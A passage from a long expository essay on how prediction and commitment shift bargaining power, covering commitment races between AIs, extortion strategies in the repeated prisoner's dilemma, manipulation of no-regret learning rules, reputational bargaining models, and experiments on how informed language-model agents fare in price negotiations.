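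With such a robot, Bob would make about $33,000 on average and Alice would make nothing from the loan. Like a predictor who makes a final offer, Bob would be giving the other side the worst odds she would accept. But Alice can foresee this, and since she would never earn back the $2,000, she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, Bob would send a robot that always cheats, so she doesn't lend either. The only equilibrium is the one they started with, in which nobody makes any money.

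Alice does better if she has a decent alternative to the full loan. Suppose she can also lend on safer terms, under which each side makes $10,000 if the robot is honest and the robot can steal only $25,000 if it isn't. Bob prefers the full loan, so he has to make his robot honest enough for her to prefer it too, which takes about 88 percent honesty. The full loan then earns her almost $6,000 on average, which is more than the simulation costs, so there is now an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates the robot and both of them profit. The alternative acts much like an outside option, because Bob has to leave her at least as much as she could get from it.

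The human in Slepnev's game gains nothing by choosing at random. Suppose she writes 9 with some probability and otherwise writes 5, and the program learns only the odds. It will ask for $1 if the chance of a 9 is above 80 percent, and for $5 if the chance is lower. Even when it asks for $1, she earns less on average than she would by always writing 9. She wants the program to know exactly what she will do, whereas unpredictability helps someone who has something to hide, such as a password.

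### What decides which result holds

Kovařík and colleagues prove that there is probably no quick general method for telling whether this kind of simulation would help in a given game. Bargaining over a surplus is a narrower problem, and the examples so far suggest that the predicted side gets most of the surplus if five conditions all hold.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The predicted side can still choose the action that the predictor foresees, and will stick to it | The predictor finds a fixed limit and offers exactly that |
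| The predicted side knows that the other side is predicting it | It has no reason to make a tougher demand, and the predictor uses what it learns |
| The forecast is accurate, and the predictor trusts it enough to act on it | Tough demands often end in no deal |
| The predictor would rather give way than have no deal | The predictor refuses, or hits back |
| The predictor hasn't already fixed its own action | A tough demand may meet another one, and both sides get nothing |

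A responder in an ultimatum game often fails the first condition, because he won't stick to his plan once he sees a low offer. Most of ZipRecruiter's customers failed the second, since few would have known that prices varied.

The human in Slepnev's demand game meets all five. Her task is easier than the responder's, because she writes one number and cannot back down, while he still has a decision to make after he sees the offer. She therefore needs no bet, contract or temper to hold her to her demand. This difference is a large part of why prediction favours the predicted side in her game and the predictor in his.

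In practice, sticking to a refusal is harder than meeting the other conditions. People can often find out that someone is predicting them, and a predictor that makes many forecasts will learn how far it can trust them.

Nearly everything in this section assumes that the predictor always best-responds to what it foresees, and the fifth condition goes together with this. Kovařík and colleagues adopt the assumption to rule out threats that a simulator wouldn't want to carry out, and they say it somewhat limits how widely their results apply. Slepnev's human relies on it completely. If she believed the program would answer a 9 with a 5, even though that would leave the program with nothing, she would write 5.

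## Can the predictor win back the advantage by committing first?

To get $5 from Slepnev's human, the program would only have to decide how to respond to a greedy demand before finding out whether she is making one. It could still predict her just as well.

A predictor that binds itself in this way becomes the leader and can demand as much as its opponent did. If the opponent knows that the program will write 9 whatever she does, her best response is to write 1. In Chicken, Ana can bind herself to drive on even if she foresees a crash, and Ben then does best to swerve. In the commitment game, Ana can bind herself to play Down. Ben's best response is then Left, and Ana wins back the dollar she lost by being able to simulate him.

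| Game | Predictor's payoff if it best-responds | Predictor's payoff if it binds itself first |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game over $10 | $1 | $9 |
| Chicken | 2 | 4 |
| Commitment game | $1 | $2 |

Like Schelling's house buyer, the program has to make sure the other side knows it is bound. The human can't simulate the program to learn its rule, the way it simulates her to learn her demand, so someone has to show her the rule. People may find an AI's commitments hard to check.

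The program also has to commit to its rule before it makes its forecast. Once it has predicted that the human will write 9, it can no longer gain by changing the rule, even if she hasn't written the number yet.

### Why updateless agents might do this

An agent that follows UDT seems well suited to this. In the wiki entry *Ultimatum Game*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) describes an updateless responder facing a proposer who simulates it and best-responds. The responder does best by refusing any offer below $9, because the proposer foresees this and offers $9.

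The program in Slepnev's game was updateless too, but it got only $1 because it had calculated the human's 9 before choosing a policy. To avoid this, it would have to choose as if it hadn't done that calculation. But it can't ignore everything it has worked out, or it couldn't calculate what any policy would earn. It has to decide which of its conclusions may influence its choice, and nobody has found a general rule for that.

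Two updateless agents would each want the other to treat its policy as fixed. Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare" and says nobody has derived a formal solution.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky suggested an informal solution. Suppose a responder thinks $5 of the $10 is fair. If he always accepts less, a proposer who predicts him will offer less. If he refuses everything below $5, he and a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair will both end up with nothing. So he accepts low offers sometimes, but rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

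A proposer who offers x keeps 10 − x if the responder accepts. The responder therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/(10 − x), so the proposer averages just under $5. The last two columns of the next table show how often people accepted each offer in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, and what a proposer would have earned from them.

| Offer | Rule accepts just under | Responder's average under the rule | People who accepted | Proposer's average against people |
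|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

(The rule always accepts exactly $5.)

People refuse low offers much more often than the rule calls for. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense when some responders are pushovers, because proposers will make low offers in the hope of meeting one. If 30 percent of responders would take $1, for example, the offer is unprofitable only if the other 70 percent accept it no more than about 36 percent of the time. If more than 56 percent would take it, a proposer who can't tell which responders are pushovers gains from offering $1 even if everyone else always refuses.

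The program can use the same rule against the human who demands $9. When it predicts a 9, it writes 1 with a probability just under 5/9. Otherwise it writes 5, and both get nothing. She then averages just under $5 by demanding $9, so if she knows the rule, she does slightly better by writing 5 and getting $5 for certain. The program's payoff then rises from $1 to $5.

If she doesn't know the rule, or doesn't believe it, the program averages 56 cents instead of the $1 it would get by giving way. Suppose the program meets many people who would all write 9 if they expected it to give way. The randomised rule earns it more than giving way if slightly more than one in ten of them change their demand to 5. Always writing 5 earns it more than giving way only if more than one in five change.

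Yudkowsky would apply the rule even to a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9. If somebody designed the robot to be stubborn, he would offer it $9 at most 55 percent of the time. If simple stubborn programs got better deals, everyone would have a reason to become or build one. A field that yields a disappointing harvest is different, because refusing the harvest wouldn't make any field yield more.

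### The predicted side can do the same

Ben can use this rule against Ana when she makes the only offer. If she knows he follows it, she averages just under $5 from any low offer, so she offers $5. The rule therefore leads to an even split whichever side predicts the other.

Ben has two difficulties that the program may not have. He has to refuse whenever the roll requires it, even though by then he would rather take the money. The dice also have to be unpredictable. If a single roll settles his answer to every offer and Ana can foresee it, she offers the lowest whole-dollar amount, from $1 up, that he will accept on that roll, and keeps about $7.70 on average. A person who picks "at random" in his head may have no protection against someone with a good enough model of his brain.

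### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

The rule doesn't define what is fair. Suppose Ana sincerely believes she deserves $6, and Ben thinks $5 is fair. She offers him $4, and he refuses about one time in six. She averages just under $5 and he averages $3.33, so their disagreement wastes about $1.67 of the $10. Ana gains nothing by exaggerating her claim, but both lose money when they sincerely disagree about what is fair.

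*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an earlier version of the idea that doesn't use randomness. Each side lists the deals it would accept, starting with the one it thinks fair. If that deal gives both sides 100, the next might give the side making the list 98 and the other side 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. Each step is worse for both, so neither side gains by pretending to have a more selfish idea of fairness. The two lists can meet at a deal somewhere between the two sides' ideas of fairness, but that deal wastes some of the surplus. Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give the parties no reason to lie about their preferences.

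When two similar people divide $10, an even split is the obvious standard, but small complications can produce rival ones. Suppose the sponsor's rules cap Ben's share at $6 and leave Ana's uncapped. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which still gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, so Ana gets $6.25 and Ben gets $3.75. If Ana believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and Ben in the Nash standard, their claims add up to $11.25. Under the randomised rule, Ben would refuse Ana's offer about one time in five.

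### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) worries about agents that respond to such disagreements less gently. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how they came to face their options. They give in to credible threats, and they threaten anyone they expect to give in. Each does better by committing before it learns what the other has done, because once it knows, it can only adapt, so each hurries to commit.

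Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $10, and each can commit to demanding $9 before knowing whether the other has done so. If only one commits, the other sees it and takes $1. If neither does, they split the money evenly, and if both do, they get nothing. Ana does better on average by committing if she thinks Ben is less than 80 percent likely to commit too. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits with a probability of 80 percent. Both therefore commit 64 percent of the time, and each averages $1.80, compared with $5 if neither could commit.

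Both sides also have an incentive to commit early, before they know much about each other. Thinking longer would help them work out what to demand and what the other side might consider reasonable, but the longer an agent thinks about its opponent, the more likely it is to learn something it will then have to adapt to. Good predictors are especially exposed to this risk, because they may foresee the other side's demand without meaning to.

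In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

People seldom ruin each other like this, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs might. An AI could make drastic commitments by changing its code, could prove them more easily than a person could, and might have less of a reputation to protect. He thinks disaster is possible enough to deserve much more thought, but he doesn't claim it is likely.

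### Would advanced agents avoid the race?

The randomised rule offers a reason for optimism because it removes Ana's incentive to commit first. If Ben waits and then accepts a $9 demand just under five times in nine, Ana gets slightly less than $5 on average by committing to that demand. If he commits too, she gets nothing. She does better by waiting, whatever she thinks he will do.

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this assumes too much, because Ben's rule deters Ana only if she chooses her policy in response to his. Ben didn't choose his policy in response to hers because he didn't want her to exploit him, and she may have reasoned the same way. If she bound herself to $9 because she expected most people to yield, his rule comes too late to change her mind. Some peaceful deal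 is always better for both sides than war, but an agent that doesn't yet know whom it will face may still consider a risk of war worth taking.

He also doesn't expect all capable agents to settle on the same way of bargaining. How well a policy does depends on which other agents it faces, and different agents will have met different opponents or started from different beliefs. Yudkowsky had argued partly by analogy with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Sufficiently rational agents can find a way to cooperate there, so perhaps they can also find a way to bargain. DiGiovanni answers that both players in the prisoner's dilemma want to reach the same cooperative outcome, while bargainers disagree about which outcome to aim for.

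Another hope is that advanced agents will be updateless, and so won't need to hurry. An updateless agent can think for as long as it likes and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked a fair solution. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are playing an ordinary game of Chicken. Each will drive on if it initially believes that the other will probably swerve, and since their initial beliefs may differ, both may drive on.

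Updateless agents can face this problem even when they don't avoid information. Ana can learn Ben's demand and ignore it, but she has to decide in advance which facts may change her behaviour. If she lets his demand change hers, he can exploit that, and if she doesn't, they may fail to reach a deal. Which is better depends on what she believed about him beforehand, so being updateless doesn't determine which she should choose.

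*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to hurry. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent only has to commit before it learns the other side's commitment, for instance by simulating the other side. So it should think carefully and bind itself to something moderate before looking.

The post's proposal also limits the damage when two commitments overlap slightly. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percent for every percent by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The extra destruction discourages larger demands, because without it a party could demand 70 percent in the hope of meeting a pushover and still keep 49 percent if it met someone tougher.

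Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the proposal. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any opponent that irrevocably committed itself before it could have known about the exception. This avoids a crash with such opponents, and it seems not to encourage them, since they couldn't have known about it. But if many agents add this exception, committing blindly becomes a winning move, and agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

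A commenter argued, much as Yudkowsky did about the robot, that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If most of the rocks an agent meets used to be greedy bargainers, it should suspect all of them. The author found this plausible but wasn't sure it works, because the refusal has to influence agents that may be too simple to foresee it.

DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. That seems a better reason for optimism than any of the proposed solutions, but it only makes such conflict unlikely.

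### Commitments that depend on the other side's

The commitments in these races are dangerous because each side makes them without regard to the other's. Computer programs that can read each other's code can instead make their commitments depend on that code. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and betray it otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one.

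*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to players with secrets. In its example, a country offers its neighbour a split of disputed territory without knowing whether the neighbour's army is weak or strong. If the country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong neighbour goes to war. The neighbour could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

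A conditional commitment solves this. The neighbour's device opens the country to inspectors only if the other country's device is bound to respond by offering the agreed split and not attacking. If a player submits any other device, the other players keep their secrets from it and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much, on average, as it could secure while the others were punishing it, including every such outcome that wastes nothing.

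But that still allows many outcomes. In the $10 game, suitable devices could support a 9–1, 5–5 or 1–9 split, so the two sides still have to agree on which devices to submit. The theorem shows that they can avoid waste but doesn't determine who gains.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) therefore looks for changes that make every party better off whatever their original strategies, without requiring them to agree on what is fair. For instance, Ana and Ben might arrange that if their demands clash, each gets $2 instead of nothing, while both go on making the demands they would have made anyway. It is hard to ensure that their demands stay the same, because a greedy demand is less risky when a clash still pays $2. Ben may refuse the arrangement because he expects Ana to ask for more once it is in place. DiGiovanni raised the same objection to Yudkowsky's lists of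 gradually worsening deals.

### When the informed side gains by holding back

So far, the predictor has used commitment to get more from the other side. An informed party can also gain by committing to take less, if the other side can't judge the offer and suspects a trick.

In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer who privately sees several possible policies and puts one forward. In their example, a policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, where x is random and averages 1. If the responder says no, both get zero, so any policy with x below 2 helps both. About 86 percent of policies do.

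Suppose the responder can never tell what a policy is worth to her. The proposer always picks the policy with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1.83, so she gains a little by approving. With four, it averages 2.08, so she refuses everything, although a policy picked at random would have been good for her.

Now suppose there are eight policies, and she has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. This gives the proposer a reason to be careful, and in equilibrium 84 percent of his proposals help both sides. Yet when she can't evaluate the proposal, she approves it only about 17 percent of the time, because if she approved more often, he would propose more policies that harm her.

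| How the policy is chosen | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer is bound to choose one that helps both, if there is one | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| At random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer more than doubles his payoff by committing first, and the responder gets about five times as much as before. He would do even better by letting a lottery choose. He gains from committing only when she would otherwise be suspicious enough to refuse some of the time, so he has no reason to commit when there are three policies or fewer.

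Ben doesn't need this kind of reassurance when Ana offers him $2, because he knows what $2 is worth. The proposer is more like the company owners whose buyer couldn't tell a good company from a worthless one. His promise also needs some outside enforcement, because once the responder trusts him enough to approve whatever he proposes, he would earn more by breaking his word.

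## Does repeated dealing favour the predictor?

In a single deal, a predictor that wants to lead has to show the other side its rule and prove that the rule is binding. When the same parties deal many times, the other side can learn the rule from its results. The predictor then needs to know only how the other side learns.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ana and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma again and again. In each round, both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that some simple strategies let one player force an unfair share of the gains on the other, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible.

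Ana picks an extortion factor, χ, and a strategy that guarantees the following relation in the long run, whatever Ben does:

Ana's average − 1 = χ × (Ben's average − 1)

The 1 in the formula is what each gets when neither cooperates, so the formula fixes how they share the gains from cooperating. If χ is 3, Ana gains $3 for every $1 that Ben gains. The next table gives a strategy that achieves this using only information from the previous round.

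| Previous round | Ana's chance of cooperating now | Change from the previous round | Ana's gain minus 3 × Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only Ana cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The third column counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. The last column measures gains from $1.)

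Over many rounds, Ana's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes in the third column average zero. Each change is 1/26 of the number next to it, so the last column also averages zero. This means Ana gains three times as much as Ben. Ben can affect how often each row comes up, but he can't change this ratio.

| How often Ben cooperates | Ben's average | Ana's average |
|---|---|---|
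| Never | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | $1.52 | $2.56 |
| Always | $1.91 | $3.73 |

If Ben tries things out and keeps whatever raises his own average, he will end up cooperating in every round, while Ana cooperates in only 64 percent of them. Adapting raises his average by 91 cents a round and hers by $2.73. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who improved their own scores in small steps, and the extorter reached her highest possible score in every run, but they didn't prove that this always happens. A longer memory wouldn't help Ben. Ana can't set the factor too high, however, because Ben would then have almost no reason to cooperate.

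Here Ana predicts only that Ben will adapt, not any of his particular moves. She leads by keeping her own behaviour fixed while he adjusts to it.

Press and Dyson argue that if Ben realises that Ana has a strategy and could change it, he faces an ultimatum game. He can accept 91 cents a round or defect until she lowers her factor. Defecting costs her three times as much as it costs him, but it can work only if she is paying attention. If she has left her strategy running unattended, Ben gains nothing by refusing, just as Schelling's parachutist gained nothing by arguing with a man whose receiver was broken.

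### How people respond to extortion

A factor of 3 gives Ben a quarter of the gains, and people often refuse a quarter of the money in a single ultimatum game. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether they would also resist extortion. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Two of the programs were extortionate and two were generous, meaning that they encouraged cooperation but never earned more than their opponent in the long run. The payoffs were a tenth of Ana and Ben's, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data.

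The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs did. The harsher extortionate program, with a factor of 3, averaged 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 cents it would have made from a fully cooperative opponent. The more generous of the two generous programs averaged 23.7 cents. People cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68 percent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generous programs.

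Refusing cost both sides money. When a person cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the harsher program, the person lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. People did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and gave similar financial incentives. Hilbe and colleagues therefore doubt that people refused only because they had too little time to learn that cooperating paid. They think a wish for fairness was an important reason.

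*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found that people do give in to extortion under some conditions. Its 256 students played 60 or 500 rounds against either an extortionate program with a factor of 3 or a generous one. Only half of them knew that they were playing a computer. Among those who knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, on the same scale as Ana and Ben's dollars. People's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. In the other three combinations of game length and knowledge, extortion earned no more than generosity.

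Both conditions seem to matter because people refuse partly to change the other side's behaviour, and there is less point in trying to change a machine's. Even so, the extortionate program averaged slightly less than the 3 points it would have made if both sides had always cooperated. It exceeded 3 points only late in the game, averaging 3.13 over the last 60 rounds.

People also try to extort each other. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that players succeeded only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace one of the others. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extorters and averaged 27.1 cents a round, while the other 16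 averaged 22.1 cents. The extorters' partners made only 16.1 cents. The outside option of replacing a partner therefore helped the extorters more than a clever strategy alone did. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extorters kept extorting when their partners punished them, but extortion paid only because of a bonus for finishing ahead.

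The person facing extortion can also be the one who keeps a fixed strategy. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe "unbending" strategies against which an extorter earns most by offering a fair split. These strategies rely on the extorter adapting to raise her own income, so they would fail against one who doesn't adapt.

### Selling to a buyer whose learning rule is known

Companies that buy online advertising often leave the bidding to software that learns from results. This software is usually designed to keep regret low. Regret is the difference between what the software earned and what it would have earned by making the single best bid in every round. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

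*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a seller can take nearly the whole surplus from a buyer who uses one of many standard rules of this kind. These rules are mean-based, meaning they almost always choose the option with the best record so far.

In their example, scaled here to 1,200 rounds, a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. Only the buyer knows each item's value. Together, the items are worth $600 to the buyer, and the seller can make $300 with a fixed price.

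The seller does better by giving the item to anyone who bids in the first 600 rounds and then charging $1. The software keeps a separate record for each value and continues to bid as long as the total payoff from bidding at that value is positive.

| Value of the item | Gain while it is free | Purchases at $1 | Buyer's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $75 | 100 | $0 |
| 50 cents | $75 | 150 | $0 |
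| $1 | $150 | 150 | $150 |

The seller makes $400. With a larger menu of bids, each free at some times and expensive at others, it can make almost $600. The same menu works for any distribution of the buyer's values, so the seller doesn't need to know anything about them. It needs to predict only how the buyer learns, whereas ZipRecruiter asked its customers a dozen questions to predict what they would pay. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several such buyers.

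Braverman and colleagues argue that paying $1 for something worth 50 cents looks foolish only because we know how the example ends. The software can't predict whether the high price will last. If it never bids more than the item is worth, it loses less, but the seller can still make $350 by gradually lowering the minimum bid.

The example also suggests a better rule. When the item was worth 50 cents, the software kept buying until the end and gained nothing. When the item was worth 25 cents, it stopped at round 800. If it had also stopped at round 800 in the 50-cent case, it would have kept $50. Braverman and colleagues designed a no-regret rule that also learns from what it would have done at lower values. A seller facing this rule can do essentially no better than charge the best fixed price.

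### Learning rules that resist manipulation

The same weakness appears outside auctions. Hartline (2026) explains it in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* with a game like this one, in which Ben uses a mean-based rule and Ana knows that he does.

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Middle | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana plays Up | Ana 0, Ben 0.1 | Ana −2, Ben −1 | Ana −2, Ben 0 |
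| Ana plays Down | Ana 0, Ben −1 | Ana −2, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 0 |

If Ana openly commits to any fixed mixture of Up and Down, and Ben best-responds, she at best breaks even. Instead, she plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. Ben plays Left during the first half, which gives Left a total of 50, while Middle would have lost 500. Once Ana switches, Left's total falls to zero within 50 rounds and Ben moves to Right. Middle is now his best response, but he avoids it until the end because it would have lost so much in the first half. Ana makes $2 in each of the last 450 rounds.

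Ben can protect himself by keeping a separate record for each action. Looking only at the rounds in which he played Right, he would soon see that Middle would have earned him $1 every time. Learning theorists say he has low swap regret if he couldn't have done much better by replacing one of his actions with another whenever he used it.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a learner with no swap regret limits the other side, on average, to what it could have earned by committing openly to a strategy first. If the learner has only two actions, any no-regret rule is enough to impose this limit. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any rule without low swap regret, there is some game in which the other side can exceed this limit.

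However, the other side may be able to earn nearly everything by leading. If Ana demands $9 in every round of the demand game, Ben will learn to take $1, even if his rule protects him from tricks that exploit his learning.

No-regret methods can also cost him a good deal. Regret calculations hold the other side's moves fixed, so defecting always looks better in the prisoner's dilemma. A no-regret learner would stop cooperating and get $1 a round. Ana couldn't extort anything from him, but he would make less than the $1.91 a round he could get by giving in to extortion by a factor of 3.

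*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) extends this protection to learners with a limited budget, who can't guarantee low regret because they never know whether to spend now or save. Under the paper's learning rule, the other side's gain beyond what it would get by leading grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so the extra gain per round shrinks towards zero.

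The rule has to include some randomness. Suppose Ben tries to match Ana's choice of heads or tails, and she wins $1 whenever he fails. If his rule is deterministic and she can simulate it, she wins every round instead of half. No deterministic rule is safe in every game, according to Fikioris and colleagues, although simple ones can be safe in some auctions.

Protecting several learners at once is harder. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing software faces the owner of an online marketplace. Even if each seller's rule has no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group. Collina and colleagues construct rules that protect the whole group, but the software has to find a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that in general no fast method can protect the group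 while keeping regret low, unless a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is false.

A learner may also mislead the party studying it. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that acts as if it had different payoffs. It punishes the other side for using the best leading strategy until that side gives the strategy up, and the learner still has no swap regret.

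### Pretending to be stubborn

People can similarly mislead each other by acting more stubborn than they are. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) worked out how much a person can gain from this when the other side isn't sure whether the stubbornness is real.

Suppose Ana and Ben each demand $6 of the $10 and wait for the other to accept $4. Each day of waiting reduces the value of any deal by 5 percent for both of them. There is a 10 percent chance that Ben is stubborn and will never take less than $6, and a 1 percent chance that Ana is. Otherwise, each is flexible and cares only about money.

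Waiting a day costs a flexible player 20 cents, or 5 percent of the $4 available now. The player gains an extra $2 if the other side gives way, so each has to give way at a rate of 10 percent a day to make the other willing to wait. The longer each holds out, the more likely they seem to be stubborn. At this rate, Ben would completely convince Ana that he is stubborn after 23 days, but she would need 46 days to convince him that she is.

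In equilibrium, both players must become certain on the same day that the other is stubborn, because a flexible player would give up as soon as she was sure the other never would. Ana can catch up only by giving way at the start with a probability of 90 percent. A flexible Ben therefore averages $5.80, and a flexible Ana $4. If each had a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, both would average $4 when flexible, and the other $2 would be lost to waiting.

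In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran this kind of bargaining in the laboratory, with stubborn types built into the game. Participants imitated the stubborn types, broadly as the theory predicts.

Now suppose Ana can tell whether Ben is really stubborn, and Ben knows she can. If he is, she gives him $6 at once. If he isn't, he gives way immediately, because he can't build a reputation for stubbornness and she might still be stubborn. A flexible Ben gets $4 instead of $5.80, and a flexible Ana's average rises from $4 to $5.80. Her prediction also helps a really stubborn Ben, because he no longer has to wait.

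Suppose Ana has a test of whether Ben is stubborn, and both of them see the result. She gains only if the test is right more than about 92 percent of the time. If it is right 90 percent of the time, a flexible Ben's average falls to $4.52, but a flexible Ana still averages only $4. Even when the test says that Ben is flexible, there is a 1.2 percent chance that he is stubborn. This is slightly higher than the chance that she is, so she is still more likely to give way at the start. The money Ben loses is wasted in longer stand-offs.

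In *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, one player doesn't know which of two discount rates the other has. She gets about as much as she would if she knew he was the more patient type. An impatient opponent therefore benefits from her uncertainty, and would lose that benefit if she could predict how patient he is.

Sometimes an outsider can tell a justified demand from a bluff. Ekmekci and Zhang (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, add a court to Abreu and Gul's model. One party can threaten to go to court, which would find out whether each side's demand is justified. Someone with an unjustified demand can bluff by making the threat, and may gain if the other side already thinks his demand is fairly likely to be justified. But access to the court can hurt him, because the other side sees it as a sign of weakness if he doesn't use it.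 When both sides start with almost no reputation for having a justified case, access to the court never helps him and may make him lose the dispute.

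## Do today's AI systems gain from knowing more than the other side?

In the most direct tests so far, AI agents that knew more than the other side usually did no better for it, and some did worse. Researchers can run such tests by deciding exactly what each side knows and repeating the same bargain many times. Seeing through a bluff helps a party only if it then holds out for a better deal. Theorists assume that it will, but AI systems often give in.

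### Knowing the other side's limit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba bargain over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If that never happened, both got nothing.

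The seller's minimum price for a kilogram of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. An informed agent knew the other side's exact limit, while an uninformed agent knew only the range. The same model always played both roles, with 80 trials for each combination of informed and uninformed agents. The next table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

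| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 34% | 40% |

With every model, the uninformed side got more of the surplus. When only the seller knew the other's limit, the buyer's share exceeded the seller's by 17 to 41 percent of the surplus. When only the buyer knew, the seller's share was larger by 25 to 36 percent. Suppose the seller of the rice would take as little as $1.65 and the buyer would pay up to $2.55. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's average split, the rice would sell for $2.08 if both sides knew both limits, $1.91 if only the seller did, and $2.26 if only the buyer did.

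Agents also did worse with information than without it. Compared with trials in which neither side knew the other's limit, a buyer that knew the seller's limit lost 6 to 21 percent of the surplus. A seller that knew the buyer's limit lost 15 to 19 percent, counting the few deals that failed.

Uninformed agents finished ahead because they usually opened with a price that the other side could not have accepted. Uninformed buyers opened below the seller's true limit in 66 percent of trials, and uninformed sellers opened above the buyer's in 71 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew everything. The uninformed agents then conceded more than fully informed ones, but not enough to cancel the advantage of their opening offers.

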